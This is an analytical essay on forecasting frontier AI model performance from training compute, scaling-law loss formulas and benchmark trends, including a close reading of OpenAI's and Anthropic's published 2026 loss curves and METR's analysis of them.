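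The difference is much larger for a company's whole fleet. If Anthropic had put its estimated 1.19 million H100-equivalents into one 90-day run at 40 per cent utilisation, the run would have used about 3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use less than 3 per cent of that, or about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost $140 million at $2 an hour. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

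Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 went to research and development, and the other half mainly to running models for users. In 2024, final training runs accounted for a tenth of OpenAI's research compute. If that proportion held in 2025, they accounted for about 5 per cent of its total compute spending that year.

A developer can therefore expand its fleet while its main training run gets smaller. OpenAI's research compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, yet Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. New post-training methods let OpenAI get better results from a smaller model, but they required many experiments, which would have taken longer and cost more on a model the size of GPT-4.5.

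Anthropic's chief science officer described a similar division in 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss figures on the day of McCandlish's statement. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the chief science officer thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP, but would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and RL.

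Outside observers may not know which company is using a data centre. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the first of SpaceX's Memphis sites, with more than 220,000 chips. Someone who counted those chips correctly from satellite images, but assumed they were for xAI's next model, would have been wrong about the developer. Google divides its fleet between cloud customers and its own uses, and Epoch AI estimates that between 32 and 67 per cent of it serves Google DeepMind. Meta has to divide its chips between frontier research and the systems that choose posts and advertisements.

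Capacity is most useful as an upper limit on the computing a run could use. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated how many runs of that size the largest site could complete in a month. The result can rule out a claimed run that is too large for the site, but the developer might use the same month for one large run, thousands of experiments or no training at all. To turn this limit into an estimate, a forecaster has to assume what share of the capacity goes to the run. Evidence on this share may improve, since compute allocation is one of three measures that Anthropic proposes to make public in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Even if outsiders knew the share used for all training, they would still have to work out how the company divided it among its models.

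## Predict performance from the size of the run

A forecaster with an estimate of training compute has to predict what loss a run of that size should reach, and then what a model with that loss should be able to do. OpenAI was already predicting loss accurately in 2023. Predicting ability from loss has always been less reliable, and it became even less so once developers began doing large amounts of RL after pretraining.

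### From size to loss

The usual formula for pretraining loss is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers find the other five values by training many small models and fitting a curve to the results.

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. No model can get below it, because text is never fully predictable. For example, many towns could follow "The train to", and the earlier words may not show which one the writer meant. A/N^α is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. Both terms shrink as the run grows, and the exponents α and β control how fast.

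Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind introduced this formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They fitted it to more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered much of the data from one of the 2022 paper's charts and found that the published constants fitted it poorly. They estimated E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2,085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

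Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The parameter term is 482.01 divided by 100 billion to the power of 0.3478 (about 6,696), which is 0.0720. The data term is 2,085.43 divided by 2 trillion to the power of 0.3658 (about 31,600), which is 0.0660. Adding both to E gives a loss of 1.9552. The table also shows runs with ten and a hundred times as much compute, with parameters and data growing in proportion.

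| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | A/N^α | B/D^β | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.0720 | 0.0660 | 1.9552 |
| 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 316 billion | 6.3 trillion | 0.0482 | 0.0433 | 1.9087 |
| 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 0.0323 | 0.0284 | 1.8779 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.047 (2.4 per cent), and the second by 0.031 (1.6 per cent). The typical probability of the right token rises from 14.2 to 14.8 per cent, and then to 15.3 per cent. These gains multiply across tokens, so after the first increase the model gives a 100-token passage about 100 times the probability it did before, even though the gain per token looks tiny for the money.

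The constants are specific to DeepMind's data and methods of 2022, so these losses are not comparable with the figures of about 0.9 that OpenAI reports for its own code. The largest run in the table is also far outside the range of the original experiments. DeepMind's published constants, which came from the same experiments, predict a fall of about 0.06 for the first tenfold increase and a loss of about 1.80 for the largest run. That loss is below the E of Besiroglu and colleagues, so their fit rules it out for a run of any size.

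A developer can avoid much of this trouble by fitting the curve to its own recent runs. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a held-out set of its own code, using runs with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the main run began, without using any of that run's results. It described predictable scaling as a large focus of the project.

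At Anthropic, Kaplan likewise describes loss as an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining.

### From loss to test scores

Most people outside the company care about loss only as a sign of whether the model will pass an exam or fix a bug, but scores on such tests do not follow loss closely.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced part of the difficulty to how evaluators mark multiple-choice tests. They tested models from five families, none larger than 13 billion parameters, on twelve well-known benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the score followed training compute at each stage of the marking.

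The marking starts with the probability that the model gives to the text of the correct answer, out of everything it might have written. The evaluator then compares this with the probabilities of the other listed answers, and the model gets the mark only if the correct answer has the highest probability. An invented question with four options shows how a better model can lose the mark:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
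|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Most likely wrong answer | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| Other two wrong answers together | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Correct answer's share of the four | 40% | 40% |
| Mark | Right | Wrong |

The larger model is twice as likely to produce the correct answer, so its loss on that answer has fallen by 0.69. But it has also become more likely to produce one of the wrong answers. To predict the mark, a forecaster also has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers change, and the formula for loss doesn't include them.

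Schaeffer and colleagues found that on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90 per cent of questions. When they compared the correct answer with the other options, the share fell to 40 per cent. Scoring answers as simply right or wrong weakened the relationship again, and the Brier score, which gives partial credit for confidence, did little to restore it.

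These results are for single questions. Averages over many questions are steadier, and later work has had more success predicting scores on whole benchmarks. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia and colleagues (2024) trained a "ladder" of small models with about 1 per cent of the compute needed for the two target models, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters and were trained on 4 and 5 trillion tokens respectively. They used the formula above to predict each target's loss on the correct answers of a test, rather than on general text, then converted that loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve.

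On four of eight tests, the predictions were within about 2 percentage points for both targets. The average error on the other four was 6.9 points, often because scores on those tests fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next. So even a developer with all its own data and a consistent recipe may predict one test almost exactly and miss another by more than the gap between two competing products. The targets were base models that had not yet completed the last phase of pretraining.

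Meta had already used a similar two-stage method for Llama 3 in 2024. It reported that its forecast for the largest model on ARC-Challenge was only slightly too low. In December 2025, a team at Apple argued that the intermediate stage was unnecessary. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted accuracy directly from compute with this formula:

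−log Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy, corrected for guessing on multiple-choice tests, and C is training compute. A and α differ for each test. If each tenfold increase in compute halves the left-hand side, accuracy that starts at 6 per cent rises to 25, 50, 71 and then 84 per cent. The gains are largest in the middle, which is why a benchmark can seem out of reach for years and then become too easy within two or three generations of models.

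The Apple team trained models with up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments. To test the formula, they fitted it to the smaller runs and predicted the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems. They found that this direct method extrapolated better than the two-stage one, in which an error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted accuracy.

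This is encouraging, but a factor of 6.7 is a small extrapolation. OpenAI's loss forecast for GPT-4 extrapolated by a factor of 10,000. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's results on part of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from runs that used at most a thousandth of the compute. Krajewski and colleagues note that the overall HumanEval trend was smooth, but performance on some individual problems fell as models grew.

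They also left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, because such scores were too noisy. This is sensible for fitting a curve, but it makes the method of little use for predicting abilities that small models lack altogether, which are often the ones a regulator wants to know about. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who commented when OpenAI published its losses in 2026 that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

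### Forecasts from public models

Outsiders rarely have the money to train a series of models of increasing size, but they can use models that other people have already trained and tested. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) does this with benchmark scores for about 100 public models. A model that was good at one test was usually good at the others, so a few underlying measures of ability explained most of the differences in scores. Within a family of models from one developer, these measures rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute, but some families gained much more ability than others from the same amount of compute.

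That last finding limits what an outsider can predict from compute alone. If a developer has published several models made in the same way, a forecaster can extend their trend line to estimate how a larger model will perform. But that estimate may be wrong if the developer has since changed its data or methods, and developers usually don't announce how much has changed.

Ruan and colleagues also predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent from its scores on simpler tests. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) extended this approach to future models. It compared direct forecasts from compute or release date with forecasts that first predict a general measure of ability, such as a rating based on people's preferences between answers. Its preferred method, which started from the release date, predicted that by the beginning of 2026 the best agents would solve 87 per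 cent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The best published score then was about 81 per cent, from Claude Opus 4.5. The forecast was about six points too high, a good result for a method that used no information about any particular training run.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked what score a developer could hope to reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. They used about 5,000 existing results and tested more than 2,000 further models. Many of these models shared a base model and differed only in post-training. For each test, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute. About 2 per cent of models should score above this curve, so it reflects very good post-training without depending on the luckiest results.

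At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curves reached 56 per cent on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, 54 per cent on the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics test, and 42 per cent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The team tested whether the curves lasted by fitting them to models from one period and comparing them with models from the next. Four of the six curves hardly moved. The mathematics curve kept rising, so newer models beat the old limit with the same pretraining compute. The instruction-following curve also moved, but less.

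The stable results may partly reflect how the public leaderboard scores its tests. It scores the four stable tests from the probabilities a model gives to the listed answers, so a model gains nothing by reasoning at length first. For mathematics and instruction-following, the model has to write a response, which post-training can improve. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when comparing base models with finished ones. The base models were already close to the curve on MMLU-Pro but far below it on mathematics.

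They also found that compute predicted the best post-trained scores better than it predicted base model scores. When they ordered models by compute, the next larger model scored lower about 30 per cent of the time among base models, but only about 5 per cent of the time among the best post-trained models. A weak score from a large base model is therefore poor evidence that the final product will be weak.

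### How post-training breaks the link

Developers measure pretraining loss on the base model, so it doesn't reflect improvements from post-training. This matters much more now that developers use RL to teach models to solve long problems than it did when post-training mostly taught them to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

Kaplan's article of 4 December 2026 shows how large the effect can be. The scores below come from Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, as 机器之心 reports them.

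| Model | Base-model loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Each company measured loss on its own code, so a reader can compare OpenAI's losses with each other but not with Anthropic's, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains. The capability scores don't depend much on Anthropic's choice of index. On the public version of the index, Epoch AI puts GPT-4o at 128, o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1.

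GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1, released seven months later, scored 15.5 points more. At the rate of 6 points a year that Epoch AI found for non-reasoning models, that improvement would have taken more than two and a half years. Ranking GPT-4.5 and o3 by loss would even have put them in the wrong order. GPT-4.5's base model predicted text better than o3's did, but GPT-4.5 scored 12 points less than o3.

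The Claude figures show the same thing within one product line. Between June 2024 and February 2025, Anthropic's score rose by 10.5 points with no measurable change in loss. Smaller mismatches also appear in 2026. For example, Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points more than Fable 5, although its loss was only 0.002 lower.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 to RL. RL was probably the main cause, but Epoch AI points out that developers also began to use more compute for each answer and to have models write out their reasoning at about the same time. Besides the faster trend, Epoch AI found a one-off jump in ability. Anyone predicting that jump from earlier models would have needed to know three things that they couldn't learn from the size of the run: that a new method was coming, how well it worked and when a company would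 release it.

There is still a good argument for watching loss. Pachocki holds that later methods mostly make use of intelligence that comes from pretraining. If he is right, RL achieves more when it starts from a better base model, and a fall in loss should eventually improve the finished product. But the relationship between loss and ability doesn't seem to be stable. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. Its capability scores have shown no comparable acceleration.

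*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates how much of recent progress would remain if base models stopped improving. Ivanov used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He measured each base model's loss on text and code newer than any of the models' training data, and adjusted for differences in how the models split text into tokens. He then fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its base-model loss and release date.

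By the formula's date term, if two models have the same loss and one came out a year later, the later model scores about 6.9 points more, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year over the period. Scores at fixed loss therefore rose about 52 per cent as fast as the open-weight frontier, with an interval of 35 to 75 per cent.

Suppose someone leaks the loss of a new open-weight base model, and it matches that of a model from a year ago. On Ivanov's figures, the finished model should still score about 7 points higher than the old one, which is roughly half a year of progress at the frontier.

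The formula explains 90 per cent of the variation in scores, and the result was much the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text. But he had only 19 models, and the estimate changed more when he used models from only one developer. The date also stands in for everything else that improved over those 18 months, including RL, the amount of reasoning a model does before it answers, and perhaps what open-weight developers learned from the outputs of stronger closed models.

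Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. All his models were reasoning models, so the estimate leaves out the jump from the change to reasoning. The difference between GPT-4o and o1 is more than twice what his trend would give for a full year. His figure is best read as a rate for periods when developers are improving a known method, and it could be far too low when they find a new one. He also warns that it might not hold if companies agreed to limit loss, since they would put more effort into post-training.

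### What a developer knows and an outsider doesn't

A developer about to start a large run already has most of the information it needs to forecast the model's performance. It has small models trained on the same data with the same design, it knows the number of parameters and tokens, and it measures loss on the same held-out set. It can also put the small models through the planned post-training and see how much they gain. The forecast can still be wrong, especially for RL, where results from small trials are harder to extrapolate.

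An outsider usually has an estimate of compute and little else. The formula from the start shows which missing facts matter most for loss. The table takes the run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a predicted loss of 1.909, and changes one assumption at a time.

| What the outsider is unsure about | Assumption | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| How the compute was divided | Between 20 and 120 tokens per parameter | 1.909 to 1.914 |
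| Total compute | Up to three times higher or lower | 1.893 to 1.929 |
| The developer's algorithmic efficiency | Up to six times better or worse | 1.884 to 1.943 |

For a given amount of compute, the division between parameters and data hardly affects the predicted loss. An outsider can therefore be quite wrong about a model's size and still predict its loss well if the compute estimate is right, but the same mistake may also have thrown off that estimate. Even a compute estimate that Epoch AI labels "confident" leaves a range of predicted loss nearly as wide as the improvement from a tenfold larger run.

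Efficiency causes the widest range. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI estimated that developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same level of ability. The table's last row therefore compares a developer that is a year ahead of the average with one that is a year behind. This comparison simplifies by treating better methods as extra compute, and it leaves out post-training. The estimate is an average over many models, and an outsider cannot directly measure one company's efficiency before it releases the model.

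OpenAI published a loss and a date for each base model but no training compute, which limits how much the losses help in predicting performance from the size of a run. Raschka said he would still love to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without the compute figures, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the recent fall in loss came from larger runs and how much from better methods, or fit a scaling law that would apply to the next model.

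Anthropic's figures suggest that forecasts based on the size of a run can no longer ignore algorithmic efficiency. According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that improvements in algorithms now dominate the growth in ability, so much so that total training compute predicts ability much less well than loss does. A forecaster who assumed that a record-breaking model needed a run of record size would have been wrong about at least some of the Claude models of 2026.

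GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so a forecast from compute alone would have placed it slightly behind. Epoch AI instead describes GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4.5 as about as large as an average year of progress at the frontier. That put GPT-5 on the industry trend, so its release date predicted its ability better than the size of its run did.

For most frontier releases, an outsider should start from the release-date trend and let compute move the forecast only a little. Compute deserves more weight when the developer has kept the same data, design and post-training and changed mainly the size of the run. It can also help when a company is spending far less than its rivals and has no record of unusual efficiency. If the developer used a new post-training method, the forecast range should be wider, mostly upwards, because the largest surprises of 2024 and 2025 came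 from methods that improved models without making their base models any better at predicting text.

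## Read the loss figures that developers publish

Outsiders normally have to predict a frontier model's loss, but in late 2026 two developers published some of their figures. OpenAI released the losses of 13 base models on 22 November, and Anthropic released its own loss curve on 4 December. These figures describe pretraining more directly than any press report does. Reading them is much easier than working out why they changed and which comparisons between them are fair.

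### OpenAI's series

Every figure in OpenAI's series is a loss on the same text, a fixed set of the company's own code that it kept out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI has tracked loss privately since at least 2019 and has measured it on internal code since GPT-3.5. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* says OpenAI prefers internal code to public tests, which GPT-4.5 might have memorised. OpenAI used this measure well before it proposed industry limits based on it, so it probably didn't choose the measure to support the proposal.

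The last column of the table converts each loss into the typical probability that the model gave to the right token.

| Model | Released | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.904 | 40% |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 41% |
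| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | close to GPT-4 | about 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | close to GPT-4.5 | about 42% |
| First models to resolve open mathematical problems | 2026 | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Unreleased model | – | 0.732 | 48% |

Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then barely moved for almost three years, except in GPT-4.5, whose gain the next models did not keep. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, loss began falling again with GPT-5.3. But GPT-5.5 only matched GPT-4.5, so in April 2026 OpenAI's released models had roughly the same loss as its best base model 14 months earlier. Nearly all the reduction below that level came in the next seven months.

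The figure of 0.76 is easy to misuse as a threshold for other companies' models. OpenAI's models began to resolve open mathematical problems at about that loss, but only after OpenAI's own post-training. GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss but very different abilities, so another company's models could begin to resolve such problems at a higher loss, or still be unable to at a lower one.

Pachocki also used the series to forecast "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he added that he doesn't know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). As loss falls past 0.693, the typical probability of the right token rises above one half. This helps in picturing the range, but there is no known reason why anything special should happen there.

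### METR's two-line fit

Two days after the release, Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the series. A fit of this kind, in which the second line starts where the first one ends, has the form:

L(t) = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − T)

L(t) is the loss at time t, and T is the date of the break. Before T the last term is zero, so loss changes by b per year. After T it changes by b + c per year. A program tries many possible break dates. For each one, it finds the values of a, b and c that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the points. It then keeps the date with the smallest sum.

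METR's best break date was February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year before that date and 0.156 per year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. In the formula, b is −0.022 and c is −0.134. METR left OpenAI's unreleased model out of the fit.

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because setting c to zero reduces them to a single line. A reader made roughly this objection to *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong post about METR's measure of task length. Statisticians correct for this by penalizing each extra parameter in the formula. Epoch AI used one such penalty, the Bayesian information criterion, in its study of capability trends. With 13 points, the second line must reduce the squared error by about a third to offset the penalty for adding c and T. It probably does so for OpenAI's series, because the fall in 2026 is much larger than the earlier changes.

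Prediction is a harder test. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, checked it against later models, then added a point and repeated. Each curve needed at least four or five points before the first prediction. Epoch AI also dropped points to see whether the ranking of the curves changed. The second line can't yet be tested this way because OpenAI has released only a few models since February 2026, and the line uses them all.

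With so few points, each one strongly affects the slope. Suppose OpenAI released four models three months apart, and the loss figure for the last was wrong by 0.02. The slope of a line fitted to the four would change by 0.024 a year, which is more than METR's rate before 2026. The same error in the last of nine models spread over three and a half years would change the slope by only 0.003 a year.

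An error of that size would not erase a fall of 0.156 a year, and the measured drop is almost certainly real. But the few points can't show whether OpenAI has moved to a faster rate or made a one-time improvement that reached its products in stages, since the two look much the same over nine months.

The figure of "seven times" is less certain than the fall itself, because it comes from dividing by a small earlier rate. METR has since given a range of about four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. With the recent rate held at 0.156, that range implies an earlier rate of between 0.016 and 0.039. Loss fell by only about 0.004 a year between GPT-4 and o3, so much of the earlier slope comes from the one large drop between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

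Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of rate. Starting from 0.732 in late November 2026, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at METR's recent rate, eight months at its average rate since GPT-4 (about 0.05 a year), or nearly a year and a half at METR's earlier rate.

### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster

The explanation that attracted the most attention is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. Coding agents can run more experiments, clean more data and test more designs, which could each lower the loss a developer gets from the same compute. Don't Worry About the Vase took the figures as further evidence that progress is accelerating and will probably keep accelerating. The timing fits, since agents became much more useful to developers over the same period.

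But the timing also fits other causes, and progress has sped up sharply before without much help from agents. nostalgebraist pointed out that nobody credited agents with OpenAI's 2024 acceleration in capability scores, because agents were not yet good enough. An outsider would need evidence from inside a company to see how much agents contribute, and METR had to leave most of the best evidence out of its published assessment of Anthropic.

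In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw offered a more ordinary explanation and called it the null hypothesis to beat. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and trained bigger models on the large stock of chips it had built up in the meantime. gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw also estimates that five or six months separated Spud from the model behind GPT-6.2. Outside estimates say the largest runs last three or four months, so OpenAI had time for at least one further increase in scale, or for several that overlapped.

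gw doesn't claim that this is definitely right, but thinks METR was wrong to leave it out. The criticism seems fair. OpenAI's own series shows the long flat stretch that gw's explanation requires, and the break comes at about the time of Spud. The flat stretch also makes a large jump less surprising, because a company that falls behind what its chips and methods allow can improve quickly when it catches up.

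The size of the fall is evidence against catch-up as the whole explanation, but doesn't rule it out. Loss fell from about 0.90 to 0.732, a drop of about 0.17, or about twice the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Only about 0.03 of that was needed to match the loss GPT-4.5 had already reached. OpenAI must have greatly increased its compute, its algorithmic efficiency or both, and it has not published the compute. Catch-up and help from agents could also both have contributed, since agents may have helped with the research that OpenAI applied in 2026.

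A change in the training data could make the fall in loss look more general than it is. The test set is code, so a developer that trained on more code, or on code more like its own, would probably lower this loss more than its loss on ordinary prose. Raschka gives deciding how much code to put in the training mix as an example of unglamorous work that still produces gains.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured how much data matters by training small models with different combinations of the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data was worth a 12.0-fold increase in compute, and better model design and training methods were worth a 3.7-fold increase. Patel and Han compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because loss on a fixed text would not fairly compare models trained on different data.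 OpenAI's series uses loss on a fixed text to compare such models. But Patel and Han tested only tiny models, and they suspect that careful data selection matters less for large ones.

Ivanov's results for open-weight models hardly depended on which kind of text he used to measure loss. This is some evidence against a narrow effect on code, but only weak evidence about OpenAI's data in particular. A larger share of code would also help anyone who uses the models to program, even if it misled someone who took the loss as a measure of general intelligence.

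OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its loss chart may not correct for the change. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to need fewer tokens for the same text. Each token then covers more text and is harder to predict, which raises the loss per token even if the model is no worse. If the new tokenizer needed 5 per cent fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.86 on GPT-4's scale. GPT-4o's loss would then be about 0.05 lower than GPT-4's, although the two look roughly equal on the chart.

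This could make the earlier trend too flat and the ratio too high, but it can't explain the break, which came almost two years later. A second, undisclosed tokenizer change in 2026 could in principle explain it. The new tokenizer would have to produce 19 per cent more tokens to lower the loss from 0.904 to 0.76 with no change in the model. That would lower the loss in one sudden step, whereas it seems to have fallen over several models.

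The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord raised the broader worry that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but thinks it possible, and OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out set is small. All the models predict the same code, so a particularly hard file raises every model's loss and mostly cancels out when they are compared. A small set is more of a problem if it over-represents a kind of file that OpenAI's newer models happen to be much better at, because the average will then exaggerate their progress.

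The dates could also distort the slope. OpenAI plotted released models by release date, although a model's loss is set by the time pretraining ends. Suppose one model finishes pretraining a year after another, and the company cuts the time from the end of pretraining to release from eight months to four. The releases are then only eight months apart, and loss appears to fall 1.5 times as fast as it did. An error of that size could explain part of a sevenfold change but not most of it.

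Of these explanations, gw's needs the fewest new assumptions, so a forecaster should probably give it more weight than the idea that agents alone caused the break. More code and faster releases may also have made the change larger. The next few models will help test gw's explanation, because a company that is catching up should slow down once it has caught up. More detailed figures from OpenAI would settle some of the questions sooner.

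| Explanation | What it predicts | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| AI is speeding up research | Loss keeps falling at the new rate or faster, and falls faster at fixed compute | Training compute for each model, and losses from small trial runs of successive recipes |
| OpenAI caught up after a delay | Compute per run jumped in 2026, trial-run results had improved steadily since 2024, and the fall will slow | The same data, with the dates and sizes of failed or abandoned runs |
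| More code in training | Loss fell much less on prose than on code | Losses on several kinds of text, and the share of code in each model's training data |
| A tokenizer change | Loss per byte shows a smaller change, or none | Loss per byte for every model |
| A measurement artefact | The break shrinks or vanishes on another set of code, or with other dates | A second held-out set, margins of error, and the date each pretraining run ended |

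Trial-run results would be the most useful of these, because they separate the effect of better methods from the effect of larger runs. They are also among the figures developers have most reason to keep from competitors.

### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in direct response to Pachocki's. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, says it runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models. Three of the models on it are unreleased, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心.

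Anthropic's losses are far lower than OpenAI's, at 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet against about 0.904 for GPT-4o. Each company measures loss on its own code with its own tokenizer, so the gap doesn't show that Claude is three times better at predicting code.

Davidmanheim attributes the gap to Anthropic's use of many more tokens per word. If OpenAI's tokenizer cuts a file into 1,000 tokens and the loss is 0.904 per token, the negative logs add up to 904. If another tokenizer cut the same file into 1,500 tokens and the model predicted the whole file equally well, the sum would still be 904, but the loss would be 0.60 per token. The extra tokens are mostly easy to predict, such as the end of a word whose beginning the model has already seen.

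The difference in tokenizers is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The second tokenizer would need about 3,240 tokens for the file, more than three times as many as the first, to lower the loss per token from 0.904 to 0.279. Anthropic's code may be more repetitive and so easier to predict. Claude may also have been the better predictor, but we can't tell from the published figures how much each cause contributed.

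Measuring loss per byte would remove the effect of the tokenizer but not the difference between the two codebases. For a fair comparison, both companies would have to test their models on the same text that neither had trained on. Someone outside both companies would probably have to write or collect that text and keep it secret.

Faisal reports that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, and even that needs care. A fall of 0.01 is about 1 per cent of GPT-4o's loss but nearly 4 per cent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Each codebase also has its own minimum loss, which neither company has published an estimate for. Comparing the dates at which the curves bend is safer than comparing how steeply they fall.

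In an update to its analysis, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, one reason METR suggested is that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling, so Anthropic's change of pace stood out less. Anthropic's curve also had a flat stretch, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7, but it was much shorter.

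This comparison somewhat supports gw's explanation. If agents had transformed pretraining research across the industry, both curves should bend sharply. A sharp bend at OpenAI and a mild one at Anthropic looks more like a modest acceleration at both companies, plus a recovery that only OpenAI needed. But these are only two companies, and Anthropic may have started using agents for research earlier or more gradually.

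The unreleased models call for some caution too. Outsiders can't test them, the company chooses which ones to include, and the last points on a curve have the most influence on its final slope. METR left the one unreleased model on OpenAI's chart out of its fit, and anyone who fits a line to Anthropic's curve should do so with and without the three unreleased models at the end.

### Why capability scores did not break at the same time

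If loss measures something important about intelligence, a sudden improvement in loss should also appear in capability scores. So far, neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index, the MCI, shows a break in early 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports an acceleration in the Epoch index in April 2024 and one of 40 per cent in METR's measure of task length in October 2024. OpenAI's loss was almost flat throughout 2024.

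Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation in a METR research note on 5 December. A model's score may depend on at least two abilities. One is how well the base model predicts text, which loss measures. The other is how well the finished model uses extra output tokens, for example to work through a problem, find a mistake and try again. Both indices let models write as much as they need, so improving either ability can raise a model's score.

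Suppose OpenAI's best capability score rises by 14 points a year. In 2025, 2 of those points might come from better prediction, which loss measures, and 12 from better use of long answers. In 2026, the split might be 8 and 6. The trend in loss would bend sharply between the two years, while the capability score would rise in a straight line.

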